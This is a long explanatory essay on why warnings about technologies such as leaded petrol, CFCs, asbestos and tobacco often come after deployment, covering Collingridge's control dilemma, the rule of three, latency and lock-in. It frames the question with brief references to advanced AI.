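# Why warnings about a technology often come after it is deployed, and whether this applies to advanced AI

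## What counts as a warning, and what counts as late

Writers on new technologies often remark that people become concerned about the dangers only once a technology is in wide use. Asbestos, X-rays, leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer are common examples. People now make the same point in debates about advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones likely to follow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because companies and governments keep deploying it in critical services and may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm.

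The remark combines two claims. The first is that nobody recognises the danger until late. The second is that somebody recognises it early, but those with the power to act respond late. Either can happen without the other, though they look alike in hindsight because both leave a harmful technology in wide use.

Even careful writers switch between saying that a harm came as a surprise and saying that warnings about it were ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, has a preface by the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán. He wrote that asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took society by surprise, then in the next paragraph dated the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. These statements can both be true because asbestos causes several diseases. The surprise he had in mind was mesothelioma,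 a cancer, and an early warning about scarred lungs was not a warning about that. By the end of the preface he leaned towards the second claim, writing that a lack of political will seemed an even more important factor than a lack of information. The 2013 sequel, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, likewise reports that in most of the two volumes' cases, early warnings existed but no preventive action followed. The agency picked its cases largely from known harms, so this does not establish how often warnings are ignored in general.

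### Terms and dates

The asbestos example shows why it matters what a warning was about. A general warning is a claim that a technology may do serious harm, with no account of how or under what conditions. Such warnings are easy to issue and hard to act on, since most technologies eventually harm someone. A specific warning describes the harm, how it would come about and under what conditions, which gives other people something to check.

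Deployment means use outside research and testing, whether by the public or inside the organisation that built the technology. Internal use hardly matters for refrigerants, but it matters a good deal for AI because a company can use a model for its own projects before offering it to anyone else.

Five dates then make the two claims testable for any given technology:

- first use;
- wide use;
- the first specific warning;
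- accepted evidence of harm, when independent specialists broadly agree that the harm is real;
- effective action, meaning a measure that substantially cuts the harm or its cause, as opposed to the first committee or the first voluntary pledge.

Knowledge was late if the first specific warning came after wide use, and action was late if a long time passed between the warning and effective action. The evidence is accepted at some point between those two dates. Delay is much easier to excuse before that point, when the warning is still a hypothesis and may be wrong, than after it. All these dates are approximate, especially those of wide use and effective action.

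### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to cure engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel in the cylinder. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that an additive called tetraethyl lead prevented it. People had long known that lead is poisonous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) traces the knowledge to a physician in Nero's army. It also recounts that Benjamin Franklin, after looking into lead poisoning among painters and plumbers, complained about how long people can know a useful truth before they act on it.

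The warning about petrol in particular came in 1922. Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry who knew of wartime work on tetraethyl lead as a possible weapon, wrote to the US Public Health Service that the additive would be a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead oxide dust to hang low over busy streets. His warning was specific, with a harm, a route and a condition, and came before industrial production began. The Surgeon General passed the question to GM's chairman, adding that lead poisoning usually builds up from minute daily doses. Midgley replied that GM had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably hold too little lead to detect.

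Production of leaded petrol started in about 1923. In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. At least six other workers had already died at DuPont and GM sites. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. Almost at once the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that pointed to no risk for the public. GM had paid for the experiments, on terms that let the additive's manufacturer comment on and approve the drafts. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. At a one-day federal conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognized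 the danger.

He was about right. Sales went ahead, and for several decades, according to Needleman and Gee, virtually nobody outside the industry and the researchers it sponsored studied the question. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that the lead in people's bodies, which industry had called normal, was hundreds of times above pre-industrial levels. At its mid-1970s peak, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, it was off the US market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000. Nearly all other countries had followed by 2012.

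Health warnings were only part of the reason US regulators wanted lead out of petrol. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, so regulators needed to remove it. They added health grounds partly because they feared that future converters might not use platinum. Industry challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost.

This is mainly a case of late action, but accepted evidence also came late. Clark had a sound inference but no measurements. The workers who died had breathed far more lead than any pedestrian would, so their deaths did not prove what small doses do to a child. The evidence was late at least partly because the people who received the warning never arranged for anyone independent to test it.

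### CFCs

Midgley went on to invent CFCs, which manufacturers used as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. The CFC industry dates from the 1930s. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* shows that releases of the two most widely used compounds grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s.

The first specific warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came in 1974, after some forty years of use. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the surface and more skin cancer. Some CFCs last more than a century in the air, so much of the damage was already bound to happen when they published.

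It is debatable whether anyone could have seen the danger from CFCs sooner. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, people voiced fears for the ozone layer in 1970 and 1971, but they were worried about supersonic aircraft. Joe Farman, whose group at the British Antarctic Survey later measured the damage, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society had been moving too fast to notice the signs. Still, nobody seems to have put forward an earlier warning that was specific to CFCs, and by that test the knowledge came late.

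Governments acted much faster on CFCs than on lead. The United States banned CFC propellants in aerosols in 1978, acting on a chemical argument before damage had been observed, and seven years before Farman and his colleagues reported their Antarctic measurements. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979. Twenty nations signed a framework convention in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 brought binding international controls. Someone applying a stricter standard could date the response to 1989, when ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that production had to end completely. Farman thought governments recognised how serious the problem was only then.

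| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First use | about 1923 | 1930s |
| Wide use | from 1925, peaking in the mid-1970s | by the early 1970s |
| First specific warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1960s and 1970s | 1985 |
| Effective action | 1970s to 1986 (US), by 2000 (Europe) | 1987 |

Effective action took thirteen years from the first warning for CFCs and at least fifty for leaded petrol. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that difficulty and delay follow more from the discovery of a new mechanism of harm than from the newness of the technology itself. That makes the order a little surprising, since CFCs involved a new mechanism and lead had been known as a poison since ancient times. However, the article also counts a case as new when a familiar hazard turns out to do damage at doses people had thought harmless, which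 fits lead at the levels found in streets. Two cases cannot settle the point either way.

### The control dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why people often learn about a technology's harms too late to prevent them easily, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) starts from his two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects: people must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge's control dilemma is that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, society can still change the technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its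 design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but too much else had come to depend on cars (a state known as lock-in).

Collingridge treated control as a matter of degree, not as a ban or an on-off switch. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he defined controllability by how effectively, how cheaply and how soon society at large can influence the direction a technology takes. He distinguished it from corrigibility, the ease with which people can correct a particular error. He also used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. On this reading, late control is still possible, but it costs more and takes longer.

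The first half of the dilemma concerns late knowledge, and the second gives one reason for late action, which is that change has become expensive. CFCs fit the first half well. Leaded petrol at first sight does not, because Clark wrote before production had begun, and experts judged an available alcohol additive equally effective and cleaner. A defender of Collingridge can reply that an untested prediction was not enough knowledge to justify control. Henderson would have disagreed, since he had offered to investigate the lead additive only on the assumption that nobody would introduce it generally until it was proven safe. How much knowledge is enough depends on whether critics must prove harm or producers must prove safety, which the dilemma does not specify.

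Whether a warning counts as late also depends on what one calls the technology. If it is the car, lead in petrol was unforeseeable in 1908, but if it is the additive, a chemist foresaw the harm before the factories opened. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge was never very specific about "early" and "late", and they question three of his assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. He treated innovation as a line from science to the market, with little feedback along the way. He took the relevant knowledge to be factual prediction of consequences, although one can also examine what researchers intend and what their work makes possible, well before any consequences appear. And he assumed that technology is controlled from outside, which leaves out the researchers and others who shape it from within. Liebert and Schmidt add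 that this picture can encourage the fatalistic view that an established technology will continue on a fixed course.

Genus and Stirling report much the same objections, among them that Collingridge held a "machinery view" of technology in society and that the word "control" sounds deterministic. They are less critical of Collingridge himself, who wanted debate about a technology, even an established one, to continue for as long as possible and accepted that this might sometimes mean reversing deep commitments. The charge that he saw control as a single act at one moment therefore applies more to the short version of his dilemma that other authors quote than to his own work. He did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

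Croy's objection is more serious because it concerns the dilemma's logic. The dilemma works only if a society is either ignorant or too late, but most of the time it is neither, because knowledge comes by degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new in some sense, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. The record also shows that adequate control is possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits industrial democracies with remarkable success at limiting such risks since the 1970s, but concedes that rules tend to lag behind even well-understood hazards. It gives the example of the millions of dirty cars that went on the road before anybody began to clean them up.

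A more modest version of the original dilemma is still useful. Knowledge and the capacity to act are separate conditions, and either can be missing. Wide use of a technology tends to increase knowledge about it and reduce the capacity to act. The speed of each change differs between technologies, so it has to be worked out from the dates in each case.

Late knowledge and late action also need different remedies. When knowledge comes late, the remedy is better detection, such as testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and research into how harm might arise. An environmental regulator with unlimited powers would have had no reason to restrict CFCs in 1950, because nobody had described the harm they would cause. Better institutions are the remedy when people have a warning but act on it late. In 1922 the US Public Health Service had a specific warning about adding lead to petrol and sent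 an enquiry to the manufacturer. It needed the power to keep the additive off the market while independent researchers tested it.

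## Why harm is hard to see before a technology is in wide use

Even if a regulator could keep a product off the market until independent researchers had tested it, the tests would miss some harms. Some are too rare to turn up in a trial, and some take decades to appear. Others depend on how much of the product a whole society uses, or come from uses the makers never tried.

### Rare harms

Suppose that a product harms each user with the same small probability p, independently of the others. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n people in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)^n. If nobody in the trial comes to harm, p may be zero, or it may be small enough for the trial to have missed the harm by luck. The usual way to set a limit is to find the value of p at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

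(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths, provided the series had more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5%, while the rule of three gives 10%, and the gap shrinks as n grows.

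If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a harm, the harm could still affect roughly 1 person in 1,000. Among 10 million users, that would be 10,000 people.

The 95% limit is a worst case, and it ignores everything people knew before the trial. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death has not ruled out a death rate of nearly 10%, but nobody familiar with similar operations would plan on that figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit to be conservative can backfire when it is used in later calculations, and advises combining the trial results with other available information.

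The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that a single case would reveal the harm, when many harms also occur without the product. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes a stomach infection, went into routine use for American infants in 1998. Its trials had not been designed to measure the risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a few vaccinated infants in the trials did develop the condition, too few for statistical significance, and the package insert listed it as a possible adverse event. Less than a year after the launch, 15 reports of intussusception led to a suspension, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) puts the risk at about one extra case per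 10,000 infants. At that rate, a trial would have needed about 30,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of even one extra case. That case would have been weak evidence, since between 18 and 56 American infants in every 100,000 develop the condition each year anyway.

Merck, which was developing the next rotavirus vaccine, responded with one of the largest vaccine trials ever run before licensing. It enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. Heyse and colleagues report that, if the vaccine was harmless, the planners expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants in the weeks after each dose. With so few cases to compare, they could only require the trial to rule out a more than tenfold increase in risk. They also set rules for stopping the trial early, and their simulations gave an 85 to 91% chance of detecting a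 vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk.

The vaccine passed, but after it and a competitor came into wide use, researchers in some countries found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated infants to have a good chance of seeing one case at the lower rate. Trials of that size take years, and the same article estimates that rotavirus was killing 215,000 children under five a year. At some point, delaying a vaccine to keep looking for a rare harm leads to more deaths than the harm would.

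### Slow harms

Enrolling more people in a trial does not reveal harm that appears only after the trial ends. Asbestos is the standard example of long latency, a long delay between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Commercial mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that airborne asbestos dust in a workroom had proved harmful, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope.

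The first health survey of asbestos workers came three decades later. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, describes the results. Edward Merewether, a government medical inspector, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job. He found none in those with less than four years. A careful four-year trial could easily have found no harm from asbestos.

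Merewether's figures were probably too low, since he examined only people still at work and missed those who had left because they were ill. Deane had pointed out the problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who appear to thrive. When Gee visited asbestos plants as a union adviser in the 1980s, workers argued that the plants were safe because retired colleagues still came to the annual pensioners' party, but the people whose illness or death would have shown the harm were not there.

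The cancers took even longer to appear, typically 20 to 25 years after first exposure for lung cancer and about 40 years for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1955 a South African doctor noticed several cases of mesothelioma around the asbestos mines. He and his colleagues traced the histories of 47 patients and found that all but two had been exposed to asbestos, some while playing on waste dumps as children. They published their findings in 1960. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, and a few months' exposure seemed to be enough.

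Long latency also means that the evidence is out of date when it arrives. By the time it was clear that one generation of workers had been harmed, factories had usually reduced the dust, and their owners could say that the new conditions were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". A doctor made a version of the owners' argument to a British government inquiry in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century.

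France banned asbestos in 1997, Britain adopted a ban in 1998, and the European Union required all its members to have one by 2005. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) still reports 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024, most of them caused by industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. Annual deaths in the 2010s were about ten times what they had been in the early 1970s, so the death toll during the years of heavy use showed only a small fraction of the harm.

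Historians disagree about how far latency excuses the delay. Bartrip (1998) argues in *Too little, too late?* that historians of asbestos rely too much on hindsight. The early warnings were a few lines in very long reports, and compelling medical evidence did not appear until the late 1920s. The industry was small, with 3,762 workers in the 1921 British census. Asbestosis developed slowly and resembled tuberculosis, and sick workers left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them.

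These reasons explain why asbestosis was hard to notice by chance, but they are weaker as evidence that nobody could have found it. In 1899 a London doctor treated an asbestos worker who said that the other nine or ten people in his workroom had all died at around thirty. The doctor told the 1906 inquiry, but no one checked. Latency is a much better excuse for missing mesothelioma, though only until the mid-1960s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims.

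### Harms that appear only at scale

Antibiotic resistance depends on total use. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it and leaves any that can survive, which then multiply and may spread to other people. When a drug is new, resistant strains are usually rare and the patients in a trial recover. After millions of courses of treatment, the same drug may fail, even in someone who has never taken it.

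Antibiotic resistance differs from an ordinary rare side effect because it spreads. If, for illustration, one course of antibiotics in 100,000 produced a resistant strain that could pass between people, a trial of 3,000 patients would almost certainly produce none, while 10 million courses would produce about 100. A side effect at the same rate would harm only those 100 or so patients, but each resistant strain can also infect people who never took the drug. A control group would not reveal the problem either, because a resistant strain can infect both treated and untreated patients.

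Some harms are too small to measure until a technology is widely used. The CFCs leaking from one refrigerator, for example, have no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Asbestos also had an effect of this kind. Only about a third of the mesotheliomas among British women in the 2000s came from handling asbestos at work or from domestic exposure, such as living with an asbestos worker. The Health and Safety Executive infers that the background risk had risen for the whole generation, partly because so many homes, schools and offices contained asbestos. A study of asbestos workers alone would have missed this increase.

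Wide use also brings a technology into contact with other hazards. In one set of studies, asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. A trial among non-smokers would have found at most a fivefold increase.

### Uses nobody tested

A trial measures what happens under its own conditions, which can differ from those of ordinary use. Merck chose its trial sites partly for their good standard of care in treating intussusception, and staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose. Most infants who receive a vaccine get far less attention. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) points out that people who volunteer for studies can also differ from those who later use the product, for instance by being more careful about their health.

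Researchers and regulators concentrated on the factories that made asbestos products, although the insulation workers who cut and fitted the products often breathed more dust. Britain's 1931 regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake". In the early 1960s, the American physician Irving Selikoff used trade union records to study insulation workers, after a company had refused him access to its own records. He found that 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis.

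Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for. The rule of three applies only when the people in a trial are a random sample of future users, and attackers do not behave like random users. If a product fails under one set of conditions in a million, three thousand random tests will almost certainly miss the fault, and ordinary users will seldom encounter it. An attacker who searches for the fault needs to find it only once to exploit it repeatedly.

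In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol on shop shelves around Chicago, and seven people died. Even very large clinical trials of the drug could not have revealed this danger, because it came from packaging that a stranger could open and close without leaving a trace. To find it, testers would have had to ask how someone might use the product to kill.

### Ignorance, error and interest

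All four obstacles can make a harm hard to find, but people also miss harms they could have found. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, helps distinguish these cases by giving five reasons why actions have results that nobody expected. The first two are ignorance, where people lack the knowledge to foresee the result, and error, where they reason badly from what they know, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the others. Basic values can have the same effect. Finally, predictions can change the behaviour they describe. This makes successful warnings hard to count, because a warning that people act on may later look mistaken.

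Mesothelioma before the 1950s and CFCs before 1974 were cases of complete ignorance. The belief that lower dust levels must be safe was an error, because it treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Researchers still make this mistake with small studies, such as a trial of 30 people that finds no harm. Grandjean notes in *Science for precautionary decision‑making* that people often call a study "negative" when it finds no statistically significant harm, and then read it as proof that there is none.

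Merton's third cause is milder than a wish not to know, since a manager absorbed in meeting demand for insulation may never think about lung disease. Some asbestos companies went further. At Turner Brothers, a British manufacturer, a company doctor who admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil" carried out three investigations and found no excess of lung cancer. In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. He found ten times the expected risk among long-serving workers, and the directors tried to stop him publishing. The doctor's findings may have been honest errors, but by the time the directors tried to suppress Doll's, the company knew about the risk.

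Much also remains unknown because nobody is responsible for finding it out. In the 1980s the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data. Grandjean checked what 78 environmental journals had covered between 2000 and 2009. Thirteen chemicals that American regulators considered a high priority for research had a total of 352 links to articles, and five of them had none, while lead had 8,926. He attributes the imbalance partly to the scientific habit of repeating and verifying earlier work. These chemicals were already in wide use, but that alone had not produced the missing knowledge.

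### Harms that people could have predicted

People can often predict a harm before a technology is in wide use because they already understand the mechanism, as with lead in petrol. They can also predict harm when a new material shares the dangerous property of an older one. Asbestos fibres cause cancer because they are long, thin enough to breathe in and durable in the body. In 1979 Britain's Health and Safety Executive predicted that substitutes with the same form would also cause cancer, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer later confirmed this for some synthetic fibres.

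Antibiotic resistance could also be predicted before antibiotics were in wide use, even though it appears only at scale. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned against underdosing patients in his 1945 Nobel lecture, because microbes in the laboratory easily become resistant when they meet doses too small to kill them. Engineers can likewise work out how a complex machine might fail from the ways its parts fail, as they later did for nuclear reactors. Deliberate misuse is often predictable in broad terms when someone has an obvious motive and an easy opportunity.

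Harms are hardest to predict when they involve a mechanism that nobody has described or a biological reaction that current theory gives no reason to expect. Known mechanisms can also reassure people too much. Natural rotavirus infection had no apparent link with intussusception, which suggested that RotaShield's problem need not affect other rotavirus vaccines. Merck continued developing its vaccine partly for this reason, but it did not rely on the argument and still ran the large trial. The later discovery of a small risk showed that this caution was sensible.

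Knowing the mechanism of a harm also helps more to predict its kind than its size. Fleming could not have calculated how quickly hospitals would lose the use of penicillin. Mineral wool and glass fibre turned out to be much less dangerous than asbestos, despite the resemblance. The dispute over leaded petrol in the 1920s was largely about dose. Where nobody can measure the size of a harm in advance, Gee and Greenberg advise keeping exposure low from the start, even with a substitute that seems safe, so that any unexpected harm is smaller.

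## Why early warnings often fail to stop or change a technology

Sometimes people predict a harm correctly and the technology spreads anyway. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for half a century after a chemist explained why it would be dangerous in busy streets. *More or less precaution?*, David Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, lists seven barriers that he thinks explain much of the decades-long delay between warnings and action. Three concern power, including opposition from large companies and the short time horizons of politicians and investors. The other four concern knowledge, such as disagreement about how much evidence a decision needs. His list does not include lock-in, which can delay change even when everyone is honest and well informed.

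### Lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed lock-in. In his model, people choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns. Engineers learn from the faults users find, and other companies begin to make compatible equipment.

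Suppose that an established design is worth 10 units to a new user, plus 0.01 for every person who already uses it. A safer design is worth 12, plus 0.01 for each of its own users, but it has none yet. If n people use the older design, a newcomer will prefer the safer one only when

12 > 10 + 0.01n

which means that n must be below 200. More generally, the threshold is the difference in basic worth divided by the gain per user.

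Once the older design has 1,000 users, it is worth 20 to a newcomer, while the safer one is still worth 12. The newcomer therefore picks the older design, which makes it slightly more attractive to the next person. If all 1,000 users switched together, the safer design would be worth 22 to each of them, but anyone who switched alone would be worse off.

A subsidy of 1 unit per person would change nothing at this point. The government would have to offer the first newcomer about 8 units, and each later one 0.01 less, for about 800 people before the safer design could compete without help. This would total about 3,200 units, even if nobody else joined the older design in the meantime. When the older design had only 100 users, newcomers would have chosen the safer one without any subsidy. Arthur concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*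 (1983), that small subsidies cannot revive a technology the market has excluded, but large ones can drive out its rival.

Expectations can make lock-in worse. Someone may already prefer the older design when it has 150 users if they expect it to reach 500.

The better design may also never get ahead. The 1983 paper models adopters who arrive in random order, half of them leaning towards one technology and half towards the other. The lead drifts back and forth at random until one technology is so far ahead that even people who would have preferred the other one adopt it. Arthur thought this might have happened with cars. Petrol engines gained a decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better, although steam might have done as well or better with equal development.

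In the most common real case, he wrote, people adopt a technology for good reasons, but conditions change after users and equipment have adjusted to it. Britain's railways, for example, kept a gauge that he considered far too narrow for later needs. Discovering a hazard is one such change, so a society can get stuck with a harmful product even when its original choice was sensible.

Lock-in explains only some of the delays, however. Not every technology improves with use, and Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market because their inputs become more expensive as demand grows. A spray can works equally well whatever propellant other people's cans use, which may be one reason Johnson & Johnson could stop using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists reported the ozone hole.

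The example also assumes that buyers care about the safety advantage. If the harm falls on other people, as with exhaust fumes, the safer design may look no better to buyers, even when the older one has no users. A government can still ban the older design and make everyone switch at once, but companies that profit from it will usually object.

### Interests

Suppose ten companies each earn $10 million from a product that does $2 of harm to each of 100 million people. The total harm is twice the profit. Even so, each company has good reason to spend millions defending the product, while hardly any of the victims would find it worth an afternoon to oppose it, and many would not know they had been harmed.

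The European Environment Agency's two volumes mostly cover cases of known harm. Two contributors, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode, found that in virtually all of the cases, companies believed it would be profitable to continue. Most of the damage fell on society, and even when victims won compensation, insurers might pay much of it. Le Menestrel and Rode caution against blaming businesses with hindsight, because managers have mixed motives and often face conflicting pressures.

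The few companies that acted early, including Johnson & Johnson and some that gave up asbestos in the 1970s, mostly used the hazardous material in their products but did not make it. This made acting easier, because they could change suppliers instead of closing their own factories.

Tobacco companies left the fullest record of an industry resisting a warning. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954, American cigarette makers published a full-page statement in newspapers across the country that said there was no proof smoking was one of its causes and promised to fund research. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In one from 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

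This strategy exploits a difference between science and policy. Scientists want strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another, but a government may have good reason to act on weaker evidence if waiting would lead to deaths. If a company persuades people to apply the scientific standard to policy too, it only has to keep some questions open, rather than show that its product is safe. Researchers studying a disease with many causes will always have open questions. Public relations firms working for the tobacco industry even took over the phrase "sound science" to mean science that supported the industry's position.

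Gee writes that governments took more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to apply what researchers had learned about smoking and lung cancer. Campaigns to cast doubt on this research gave smokers and politicians a respectable reason to wait. The campaigns did not cause all of the delay, since millions of people enjoyed smoking and many could not easily stop. Gee also finds manufactured doubt in the histories of asbestos, benzene and beryllium, a toxic metal.

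Doubt can also persist without a campaign, because few people study the hazards. Over two decades, the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3% of that went to studying possible harms.

Tee Guidotti, a contributor to the beryllium chapter, suggests that companies quickly commit to defending a product out of "fear, denial and risk of loss". He argues that if society expects them to change course as evidence grows, it must leave them room to do so, which could mean forgiving some past liabilities. Gee expects this to be controversial. Companies that expect forgiveness might also take fewer precautions.

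### Credibility

People who warn early rarely have proof, since the most convincing proof would be the harm itself. They may have to persuade others with a small study or an argument from theory.

In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz was investigating why a number of babies had been born with severely malformed limbs. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20% of the mothers in Lenz's first survey reported taking thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also recommended for morning sickness. When he asked specifically about the drug, half reported taking it. Lenz warned the manufacturer on 15 November and a medical meeting five days later, even though the direct question might have influenced the answers and half the mothers had apparently not taken the drug. By the following March many countries had banned thalidomide.

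It probably helped that the malformations were rare and striking, and that William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion. The European Environment Agency describes three other substances on which regulators acted quickly after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or of reduced sperm production: a drug given to pregnant women, a pesticide, and vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. Lung cancer was harder to link to smoking because non-smokers also develop it.

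When the evidence is unclear, officials may judge a warning by the person who gives it, which can be unreliable. McBride later warned that another drug for morning sickness, Debendox, caused birth defects. Other researchers did not confirm this, and in 1993 an Australian tribunal struck him off the medical register for scientific fraud. Trusting his second warning because of his first would have been a mistake, and so would assuming that someone who has been wrong several times must be wrong again, especially if the claim is easy to check.

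Experts also tend to dismiss reports of things they think are impossible. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) describes how the French Academy of Sciences confidently denied in the late 18th century that stones could fall from the sky. The Academy changed its position only when the evidence for meteorites became too strong to dismiss.

Secrecy can prevent the people with the best evidence from giving a warning. In the early 1970s the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni, working for European chemical companies, found that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in rats. American manufacturers learned of his results under a confidentiality agreement. The danger became public in January 1974, when B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of the same cancer. Regulators acted within months, so much of the avoidable delay came before they knew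 of the danger.

### Attention

A government can also fail to act on a credible warning because other problems seem more urgent. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to decisions about it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that policy can remain unchanged for long periods until such an arrangement breaks down.

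A disaster can change which issues dominate debate. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and visibly harmful, and which officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them had this effect in their field. Some interest groups often tried to use an event to widen the debate, while others tried to contain it. The result depended partly on the type of event and on whether organised groups were ready to take up the issue.

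US drug law provides two well-known examples. By the 1930s, reformers widely regarded the 1906 Food and Drugs Act as obsolete. It did not require companies to test new drugs for safety, and a bill to replace it had been before Congress since 1933. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

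More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk less than six. The agency could legally seize the rest only because the company called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

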